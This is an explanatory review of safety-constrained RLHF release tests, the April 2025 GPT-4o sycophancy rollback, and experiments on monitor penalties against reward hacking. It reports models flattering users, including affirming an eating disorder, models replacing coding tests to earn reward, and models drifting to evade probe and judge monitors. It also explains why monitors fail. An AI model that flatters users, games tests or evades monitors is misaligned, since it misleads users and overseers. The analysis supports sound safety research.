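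Choosing between finished models on the same data brings back the optimizer's curse, as Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conformal Policy Control*.

A developer who gets "no solution found" may want to retrain and test again on the same prompts. If ten successive models are just over the limit and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. The developer can prevent this by planning for ten attempts and allowing each a 1% chance of wrongly passing a model that is over the limit. This keeps the total chance at or below 10%, as long as the only feedback is that an attempt failed. In the example with 400 prompts, it raises the margin from 0.51 to 0.93.

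### Results on three small models

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, but estimated the failure rate only for Qwen2-1.5B. They did 30 runs with a limit of zero and $\delta = 0.1$, each on a resampled training set of 1,000 examples. Every model from these runs passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset.

If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent runs would produce no failures about 4% of the time. The result therefore supports the guarantee, though somewhat less strongly than if the runs had been independent, because they drew on the same data. It doesn't show that the test can stop an unsafe model, since no model failed. There is also no matching figure for Safe RLHF, which might have had no failures either.

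The direct comparison used Llama-3.2-3B, with one run per method at each limit. "Safe" means the average measured cost on held-out data met the limit.

| Limit | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Safe RLHF failed at the two strictest limits, which is unsurprising because without a margin, noise alone can push a model over a binding limit about half the time. A fairer baseline would be Safe RLHF trained with a stricter limit than the real one, such as −14 when the real limit is −12. That comparison would show whether HC-RLHF's formula improves on a margin chosen by hand.

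GPT-4o-mini also compared the two methods' responses to 100 test prompts.

| Base model | Quality judged | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The helpfulness gains are too large to be plausibly due to chance, while the harmlessness gains are borderline. It is odd that the stricter method produced a more helpful model, because a stricter limit can't raise the best achievable reward. The training algorithm may explain this, since HC-RLHF used a version of REINFORCE, a simpler method than PPO, and the baseline appears to have kept Safe RLHF's PPO setup. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a safety margin doesn't reduce helpfulness.

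### What the guarantee leaves out

The 10% is the chance that a run releases an unsafe model, and the chance that a released model is unsafe can be higher. Suppose 80 of 100 runs produce a model just over the limit and 20 produce a clearly safe one. The test passes about 8 of the 80 and all of the 20, so about 8 of the 28 released models, or 29%, are unsafe.

The proof also counts "no solution found" as a safe outcome. That is reasonable if the developer releases nothing, but Chittepu and colleagues say the developer may go back to a base model, which could be less safe than the rejected model. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, from some of the same researchers, the cost model rated only 55% of a Qwen2.5-3B starting model's responses safe, even though their average cost was about zero.

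The threshold of zero is also questionable. In Safe RLHF, safety labels make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, but Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings alone. Their test can therefore show with high confidence that the average cost is below zero without showing that the responses are safe.

Even a well-placed zero doesn't protect against harm that the cost model misses. Suppose 80% of responses have a true cost of −5 and 20% have a true cost of 25, so the true average is 1, above a limit of zero. The cost model recognises three-quarters of the harmful responses and scores the rest at −5. The measured average is

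$$0.85 \times (-5) + 0.15 \times 25 = -0.5$$

With 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound is about −0.28 and the model passes. Increasing the test to 40,000 prompts would lower the bound to about −0.43 and make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

A developer could instead have people label the test responses and use the labels to put an upper limit on the share that is harmful. If they find no harmful response among 230, the true share is below 1% with 90% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 2,300 responses, again with none harmful. The test would then no longer depend on the cost model, though labellers could still make errors.

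The test also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as the test set. If 95% of the test prompts are ordinary, with an average cost of −3, and 5% are attacks, with an average cost of 20, the average across all prompts is −1.85. If attacks later rise to 15% of prompts, the average becomes 0.45, even though the model hasn't changed. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and mention users who rephrase requests to evade detection.

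The t-test can also miss rare, severe harm, because it treats the average as normally distributed. If one response in 10,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 4,000 contains no such response 67% of the time, and its standard deviation then doesn't reflect the risk. Chittepu and colleagues offer an alternative based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a known range of possible costs. For costs between −30 and 30, it would require a margin of about 1.02 with 4,000 prompts, compared with 0.16 for the t-test when the standard deviation is 8.

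### Conformal policy control

When a model fails the release test, the developer can't use any of its improvements. Prinster and colleagues instead let the developer move part of the way from a model with acceptable risk to a newly optimised one. Their method, conformal policy control, limits how much more likely a response can become:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

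In this formula, $\beta$ caps the ratio between the two models' probabilities, before rescaling makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A very small $\beta$ gives the safe model and a large one gives the new model. The table shows an invented example with three possible responses to one prompt.

| Policy | Refusal | Overview | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 70% | 25% | 5% |
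| β = 1 | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| β = 2 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| β = 4 | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| New model | 10% | 40% | 50% |

If full instructions are a violation and the developer tolerates a 15% risk, $\beta = 1$ is acceptable and $\beta = 2$ is not.

The developer can estimate these risks from the safe model's past responses, without using the new model on anyone. At $\beta = 1$, full instructions are 2.5 times as likely as under the safe model, so each recorded violation of this kind gets 2.5 times the weight. The estimate also includes one imaginary response with the worst possible loss, as a precaution. The procedure starts near the safe model and raises $\beta$ until the estimated risk first exceeds the tolerance $\alpha$. Prinster and colleagues prove that

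$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B_{\max} - \alpha)\,\epsilon$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss and $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ changes, in relative terms, when one past example changes. With a tolerance of 0.1, a maximum loss of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.05$, expected loss is at most 0.145.

This guarantee accounts for the choice of $\beta$, so the developer can try many values with the same data. It is weaker than HC-RLHF's in another way, because it holds on average over possible datasets and does not limit how often the procedure picks a policy that is too risky. The exact weights are also too slow to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them, and the proof doesn't fully cover the method as they ran it.

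They tested policy control on a language model with 14 million parameters that proposed sequences for a synthetic version of biomolecule design. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences rose above 80%. Policy control limited this share, and tolerances above 60% slightly improved the results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The paper's experiment on medical answers used a related method that filters out doubtful claims. Neither experiment involved harmful chat responses. A chatbot developer would also need to start with a model that has a known, acceptable risk, and to establish that risk with something like a release test.

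### Constraints on the whole cost distribution

HC-RLHF and conformal policy control both limit an average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* works with quantiles, where $Q(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of responses does not exceed. The trained model must improve on a reference model by at least $\kappa$:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q),\ 0\big)\,dq \ge \kappa$$

The weights $w(q)$ determine which part of the distribution matters. Equal weights treat all quantiles alike, while CVaR weights count only the worst responses.

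The formula adds up improvements and ignores quantiles that get worse. Suppose the new model's costs are 12 lower across the safest 90% of responses and 30 higher across the worst 10%. With equal weights, the total is $0.9 \times 12 = 10.8$, which satisfies $\kappa = 10$ even though the most harmful responses got worse. CVaR weights on the worst 10% would give a total of zero and reject the model. The paper's guarantee therefore assumes that no quantile gets worse, which the paper describes as typical near the end of training.

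In the experiments, a Qwen2.5-3B model trained with equal weights gave 92% safe responses according to the cost model, about the same as Safe RLHF's 93%. CVaR weights gave 97%, but weights concentrated around a single quantile gave only 88%, with large differences between runs. Constraining the whole distribution did not improve safety by itself, and the gains came from emphasising the worst responses. The CVaR model had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost among its worst responses, and its reward-model scores for helpfulness were lower.

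Results on HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts not used in training, were less clear. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR model less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, a smaller difference than the variation between runs. A model trained with a different weighting, which rises smoothly towards the worst responses, did better: it was judged less harmful on 30.4% of prompts and more harmful on 20.7%.

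## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a new reward weakens an existing check

A release test can't catch a problem that the developer doesn't measure. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after the new version did well in most pre-release checks. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

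### Release and withdrawal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

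Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In a case that Bloomberg reported and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

### OpenAI's diagnosis

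OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight relative to the others.

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

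A few days earlier, OpenAI had given a simpler explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*: it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI calls this diagnosis an early assessment, and it published neither the weights nor a comparison of models trained with and without the new signal. It also doesn't explain what the primary signal measured or describe its reward as a constrained problem, with a limit on sycophancy and a multiplier to enforce it. The check on sycophancy may have been a side effect of scoring answers for quality rather than a penalty aimed at flattery.

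### How a fixed penalty loses force

This example uses invented numbers to show how this can happen. Let $x$ be how agreeable the model is, from 0 (blunt) to 1 (it endorses everything the user says). As in the earlier chemical example, the other reward signals give $2x - x^2$, and sycophancy, the unwanted part, is $x^2$. With a penalty weight of 3, training maximises $2x - x^2 - 3x^2$ and settles at $x = 0.25$.

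Now the developer adds a user-feedback score with a weight of 2. Suppose each unit of sycophancy raises that score by 0.5. The total reward becomes

$$2x - x^2 - 3x^2 + 2 \times 0.5\,x^2 = 2x - x^2 - 2x^2$$

The penalty weight is still 3, but a unit of sycophancy now lowers the model's reward by only 2. In general, if the new term has weight $w$ and rises by $g$ for each unit of the penalised behaviour, the effective penalty per unit is $\lambda - wg$.

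The table shows what happens if the developer makes up to three changes that each lower the price by 1.

| Changes | Effective price | Agreeableness $x$ | Sycophancy $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| One | 2 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Two | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Three | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each change alone raises sycophancy by about 0.05, which a developer could easily miss, but all three together raise it by 0.94. This may be relevant to GPT-4o, because OpenAI often tests small training changes separately before combining them, and each of the April changes looked beneficial by itself.

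A new term can also weaken a penalty without rewarding the penalised behaviour. Suppose the existing weights are 1 for helpfulness and 3 for the penalty, and the developer adds a term with a weight of 4, then halves all three weights to keep the total at 4. The penalty weight falls to 1.5 while the KL penalty stays the same. With a KL weight of 1, an extra unit of sycophancy divides a response's relative probability by about 20 before the change and about 4.5 after it. OpenAI's description fits either mechanism, though its remark that users can favour agreeable answers suggests that the new term rewarded sycophancy.

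In the example, an adjustable multiplier would compensate for the changes. With a limit of 0.0625 on sycophancy, the multiplier would rise from 3 to 4 after the first change and to 6 after all three, and the model would stay at $x = 0.25$. A hinge penalty with a weight of 3.5 would keep the model within the limit before the first change but not after it. However, adjusting the multiplier requires a sycophancy score, and OpenAI wasn't tracking sycophancy in its release checks.

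### What the pre-release checks missed

OpenAI describes four main kinds of check. One is an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and OpenAI compares its results with the old version's.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on expert testing | Whether the model behaves well in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
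| Safety evaluations | Mostly malicious requests, plus topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| A/B test | User ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover it, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance and mirroring of users, but hadn't yet made either part of the release process.

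OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against the impressions of a few testers. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which training had just started to reward. A model trained on that reward should get more thumbs-up ratings whether or not its answers are better, just as a model trained against a cost model should get better safety scores from that cost model. The expert testers used neither the ratings nor a fixed list of measurements, which may be why they noticed a problem that the other checks missed.

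After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It promised to let users opt in to early testing and to explain the known limitations of each update. It also planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

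OpenAI has since done at least part of this. Its October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation set for emotional reliance, which had been only a research topic in April.

### The goblin habit

A year later, OpenAI traced a much less serious habit to a reward term. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, and rose further with GPT-5.4.

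At the time, ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality for a more playful style. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs with those words.

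The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by almost the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because it reused the model's outputs as example answers in later training. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. It had already started training GPT-5.5 by then, and that model mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy option.

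In both cases, OpenAI rewarded a style meant to please users and got an unplanned side effect. The goblin account is better supported, because OpenAI identified a specific reward and measured which outputs it favoured. The goblin failure is also simpler, because nothing in the reward had been discouraging goblins, so no existing check was weakened. The spread beyond the Nerdy setting suggests that a developer can't assume a reward or penalty will affect only the prompts it is applied to.

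### Sycophancy in later models

In training GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040. In early tests with real users, GPT-5 gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

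OpenAI doesn't say whether the test scores came from a different scorer than the one used in training. If both used the same scorer, some of the improvement could be flattery that the scorer no longer detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that forcing flattery to be subtler is a large improvement in the short term, but warns that users may eventually stop noticing the flattery.

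An outside audit also found a decline, at least in praise. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) describes the audit, in which Kirgis and colleagues held 20-turn conversations with both models in ChatGPT. The average intensity of praise and sycophancy was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5.

Less obvious forms of sycophancy remain common. Klem and Peters tested models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be at fault. Klem and Peters checked whether each model validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's account of events. They also gave each model both sides of 1,000 other conflicts and counted how often it told both parties they were right. The table combines the four measures and compares the consumer app with the programming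 interface (API) that developers and most researchers use.

| Model | App | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

These rates probably overstate the problem, because validating someone or criticising them gently can be ordinary tact, as Klem and Peters acknowledge. The differences between columns are more informative. A developer who tested only the API would underestimate sycophancy in three of the four apps. The apps may add instructions that make the model warmer, but the study can't establish the cause.

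Sycophancy is easier to see in longer conversations. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who holds a mistaken belief and responds to each correction with a new argument. They used 100 questions based on factual errors and 100 based on stereotypes. The table shows how often each model endorsed the user's belief within 5 and 25 turns.

| Model | Factual error, 5 turns | Factual error, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
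|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for factual errors include a few cases, between 2% and 8%, in which the model never gave the correct answer. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so these rates don't describe everyday use. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers, including its own, and agreed with a human annotator on 88% of a sample.

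When DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on a factual error, its written reasoning still contained the correct fact in 83% of cases, compared with 50% for Claude Sonnet 5, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the failures. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position 44% of the time, compared with 26% across all tactics.

Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better than they defend facts because safety training penalises endorsing stereotypes, while no similar training teaches a model to defend a fact against a persistent user. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the training to test it, and the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty.

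The choice of test can hide sycophancy. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), an older style of short sycophancy test gave a rate of 0% in 22 of 24 combinations of model, prompting method and question type. The paper attributes this to the test having become too easy. In tests by Tang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on 20% of the factual errors within five turns when the user followed a fixed script, compared with 50% when the user adapted.

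## Penalising what a monitor flags: experiments of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI used sycophancy scores in training GPT-5. A developer can target any known bad habit in a similar way, by building a monitor that flags it and subtracting a penalty from the model's reward for each flag. Training may then remove the habit, or the model may keep it in a form the monitor doesn't flag. To tell which happened, researchers need to know whether each answer really shows the habit, so they use small models and artificial tasks.

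In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used 670 training runs to find out when each outcome occurs.

### Three tasks with a loophole

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks. Each task allowed reward hacking, meaning the model could earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

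| Task | Intended result | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | A program that passes the tests | The program can replace the tests |
| Medical chat | Advice that agrees with a physician's | Agreeing with the patient's wrong guess earns half the reward |
| Biographies | A detailed, accurate and well-written paragraph | Detail counts double, even if it is false |

In every run without a monitor, the model learned to exploit the coding loophole, though nobody had prompted it to use these loopholes or shown it examples.

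Wong and colleagues used GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. It makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. They used 16 answers per prompt and repeated each condition ten times with the data in a different order. They counted a coding run as a failure if exploits came to outnumber correct programs, or if the share of correct programs fell below half its starting value.

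The researchers tested two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that read the model's internal activations. For the coding task, they trained it on examples of deception unrelated to programming. The other was a judge, a much larger language model (Qwen3-235B) that was given a general description of reward hacking but not told about the loophole. They set each monitor's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate and subtracted 3 points from every flagged answer, which equalled the reward for passing the tests.

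The 5% was a nominal rate for the probe, because Wong and colleagues set its threshold on the unrelated deception data. The probe flagged 9.6% of the acceptable coding answers and 51% of the exploits. The judge flagged 3.5% of the acceptable answers and 67% of the exploits.

### Real and random errors

In most runs with either monitor, the model still learned to exploit the loophole. Models trained against the judge ended up slightly better at programming than before training, but far worse than models trained without the loophole. Models trained against the probe ended up slightly worse at programming than before training.

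Wong and colleagues then simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed exploits and improved programming at least as well as the real monitors did. The 70% monitor did so despite being less accurate than the judge and the probe had been before training (86% and 76%).

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty scorers and explain what random errors do. Their formula, restated here for a penalty of size $w$, uses the monitor's recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$:

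$$\text{average penalty for a violation} - \text{average penalty for an acceptable answer} = w\,(R - F)$$

If the monitor's errors are random, the penalty still favours acceptable answers whenever recall exceeds the false positive rate, though the signal is weaker and noisier. A developer who knows both rates can correct for the errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an adjusted reward that is correct on average.

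By this measure, the coding probe and the simulated 70% monitor were almost equally informative, with $R - F$ at 0.41 and 0.40. The judge had a higher value, 0.64, but did no better than the simulated monitor. Both real monitors must therefore have had a weakness that these averages don't show.

Suppose a monitor catches every exploit of one kind and none of another. At first, 90% of exploits are of the kind it catches, so its recall is 90%. With the coding rewards, a caught exploit earns 0.5 points and a missed one earns 3.5. Training therefore shifts the model towards the missed kind and recall falls, as in the Llama 2 example. If the monitor instead missed a random 10% of all exploits, both kinds would earn the same on average, so training would not shift the model towards either.

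Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this difference directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They planted errors in a program that checked answers to arithmetic problems. When the checker rejected correct answers, training took longer but usually reached about the same final accuracy, whether the errors were random or followed a pattern. When the checker accepted wrong answers at random, the main effect was also delay.

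When the checker accepted wrong answers that followed a pattern the model could learn, training stalled early or collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with one planted pattern and 0.6% with another. The checker's errors correspond to violations that a monitor misses, because in both cases a bad answer keeps its reward.

The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the damage. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse in a case where the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. They also found that an error pattern could cause collapse while a broader version of it, with a strictly higher error rate, caused only a plateau.

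Random errors can also do harm. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training without flips. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

### When exploiting pays

The rewards in the coding task explain some of the results without any monitor evasion. A program earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, so both a correct program and a successful exploit earn 3.5 before penalties. Suppose a monitor with random errors is 90% accurate and the model solves 35% of the problems it honestly attempts. The average rewards are then

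$$\text{exploit: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

$$\text{honest attempt: } 0.35 \times 3.5 + 0.65 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

Wong and colleagues give the same two figures. They describe the last term as a penalty on the 10% of correct attempts that the monitor flags by mistake, but that would make the second figure about 1.45. Their 1.25 fits a penalty on 10% of all honest attempts, including those that fail, and only if every failed attempt at least compiles.

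At a success rate of 10%, an honest attempt earns $0.35 + 0.45 - 0.3 = 0.5$ and exploiting pays better. More generally, let $p$ be the success rate and $w$ the penalty as a multiple of the 3-point reward. An honest attempt pays better when

$$p > 1 - w\,(R - F)$$

The table applies this with $w = 1$ and the error rates measured before training.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Exploit earns | Honest attempt earns at 35% success | Success rate needed |
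|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 20% |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 | 60% |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 | 36% |
| Probe, nominal 1% | 13% | 0.8% | 3.11 | 1.53 | 88% |
| Probe, nominal 5% | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 | 59% |
| Probe, nominal 10% | 88% | 40% | 0.86 | 0.36 | 52% |

At 35% success, exploiting would have increased expected reward under either real monitor even if the monitor's recall had never fallen, though only barely under the judge. Monitor evasion was therefore not the only reason the penalties failed. The probe in particular missed too many exploits for a penalty of 3 to deter them.

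The calculation is only a rough guide. It gives exploiting a clear advantage under the simulated 70% monitor, but that monitor did at least as well as the real ones. It also uses an average success rate, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same problem. On a problem the model never solves, an honest attempt earns only 0.2 under the 90% monitor, while exploiting earns 0.8.

This suggests that easier problems should reduce exploitation, and they did. Without a monitor, all runs on the standard problems learned to exploit the loophole, but only 60% did on an easier set. Exploitation also took hold about 70 steps later on average. Wong and colleagues doubled the length of the easy runs and saw little change, so the extra correct answers had not merely delayed exploitation.

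The formula can't explain why 40% of those runs resisted, because an exploit always earns at least as much as an honest attempt when there is no penalty. The comparison within each group probably matters. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, they earn 1.1 on average, and an exploit earns 2.4 points more. At 49%, the starting rate on the easier set, the advantage is only 1.5 points. Correct programs also give training something to reinforce besides exploits.

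### Weight, threshold and form

A developer can strengthen a penalty by raising its weight, by lowering the monitor's threshold or by penalising answers in proportion to their scores. Wong and colleagues compared all three on the coding task. They measured each penalty's strength as the average amount it subtracted during the first 20 steps, divided by the average of the other rewards.

Stronger penalties suppressed the behaviour more, with a correlation of −0.65 between penalty strength and the share of runs that failed. Penalties with low weight or low recall did not reduce exploits at all. The models didn't need to evade the monitor, because the reward from exploiting outweighed an occasional penalty. The formula is consistent with this. With the ordinary probe at half the standard weight, honest attempts earn more reward than exploits only if more than 79% of them succeed. At double the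 weight, the threshold falls to 17%.

Stronger penalties also increased the incentive to evade the monitor. Wong and colleagues measured evasion of probes by applying the probe to the same text twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with the original model's. They call the difference representation drift, and a negative value means that training lowered the probe's score for unchanged text. Drift became more negative as the penalty grew stronger, though the correlation was weak (−0.24). It occurred even though training had access to the probe only through the reward.

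The form of the penalty mattered as well:

- A thresholded penalty, the standard choice, subtracts a fixed amount from every flagged answer.
- A proportional penalty subtracts more the higher the monitor's score. Like the linear penalty, it also charges for low scores.
- Dropping, which Wong and colleagues call screening, removes flagged answers from the training update, so they earn neither a reward nor a penalty.

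With a proportional penalty at double weight, 40% of the probe runs collapsed. The models stopped producing correct programs and the monitor stopped flagging them. At this weight, the average penalty was nearly as large as the reward for correctness, so the monitor's score influenced training more than the program's correctness did. Collapse was rare elsewhere. There were 12 cases in all 670 runs, and two of these occurred under a different reward and were unrelated to avoiding a monitor.

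Dropping flagged answers prevented drift in the runs that used a probe, but in some of those runs the model still exploited the loophole through errors the probe had made from the start. Dropping flagged answers had no benefit in the runs that used judges.

Dropping exploits from training can fail even when every answer is labelled correctly. In one such test, 4 of 10 runs still learned to exploit the loophole. The labels counted a program as an exploit only if it also failed the real tests, so training kept programs that replaced the tests but were otherwise correct, along with failed attempts to use the loophole. These became more common, and successful exploits followed. A penalty would have lowered the reward for exploits, whereas dropping them gave the model no reason to avoid them.

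Each condition had only ten runs, so the share of failures has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Small differences between two settings could easily be due to chance.

Counting exploits does not show whether training has weakened the monitor, as one probe run illustrates. The probe's threshold was so low that it flagged about 60% of answers at the start, all of them by mistake. By the end it flagged almost none, because the model had learned to avoid false alarms. The model never learned to exploit the loophole, but when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on stored exploits from other runs, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%. Studies of penalties on written reasoning have likewise found that the reasoning can become less informative while the unwanted behaviour continues.

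### Errors that monitors share

A judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during training. Qwen3-235B and the more capable GLM 5.1 were almost equally accurate on stored coding answers, at 85.7% and 85.2%, but models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3-235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3-235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

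Wong and colleagues also checked whether training against one judge affected others. In three of the runs that used Qwen3-235B as the monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by 43%. They then scored the same runs with three judges not used in training.

| Judge | Used in training | Loss of accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 43% | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 34% | 19% to 50% |
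| Kimi K2.5 | No | 33% | 14% to 51% |
| GLM 5.1 | No | 30% | 12% to 48% |

The intervals are wide, but all three exclude zero. Much of what the model learned about one judge in training evidently worked on the others too. All four judges received the same prompt, which may have made their errors more alike. Wong and colleagues say stronger judges or better prompts might do better.

Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges together provide about as much information as two independent ones. If three judges each miss 30% of violations, all three miss the same violation only 2.7% of the time when their errors are independent, but 30% of the time when they always miss the same ones. A monitor kept out of training is therefore a weaker check if it resembles the one used in training.

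A monitor can also lose accuracy simply because the model it watches improves. In another study in the survey, a checker that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

More relevant training data helped a probe prevent drift only in repeats of the runs that supplied the data. Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on answers from three earlier coding runs that had learned to exploit the loophole. When they repeated those runs with the probe as monitor, none exploited the loophole and there was no drift. On seven runs with a new data order, the probe still suppressed exploits, but drift reached −0.32, similar to the −0.24 for the original probe. Few developers could afford to repeat the first result with a large model, since they would have to train it once to build the probe and then run the same training again.

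### Medical chat and biographies

Wong and colleagues used what they learned from the coding task to improve the monitors for the other two tasks. They lowered the thresholds to raise recall and replaced some of the hardest prompts with easier ones. They also switched to a more capable model for the judges and, with probes, dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them.

The medical chat task is a small-scale version of GPT-4o's sycophancy problem. Half the patients suggest a correct diagnosis and half a wrong one. A correct answer earns 1 point, and agreeing with a wrong suggestion earns 0.5.

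Agreeing with the suggestions earns a high reward, though Wong and colleagues call it a suboptimal strategy. A model that always agreed would average 0.75 points. If other wrong answers earn nothing, a model that ignored the suggestions would have to answer more than three-quarters of the questions correctly to score higher, and Qwen3-4B started at about 25% on the standard prompts.

The original probe flagged only 18% of sycophantic answers, so it is unsurprising that its penalty did not reduce sycophancy. The improved probe flagged 75% and cut sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a monitor. It also flagged 48% of acceptable answers, but because training dropped those answers without penalising them, performance fell by only 1.2 points. The original judge reduced sycophancy slightly, and the improved one cut it by 23.2 points without lowering performance. Both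 improved monitors reduced sycophancy to the level of models trained without the loophole.

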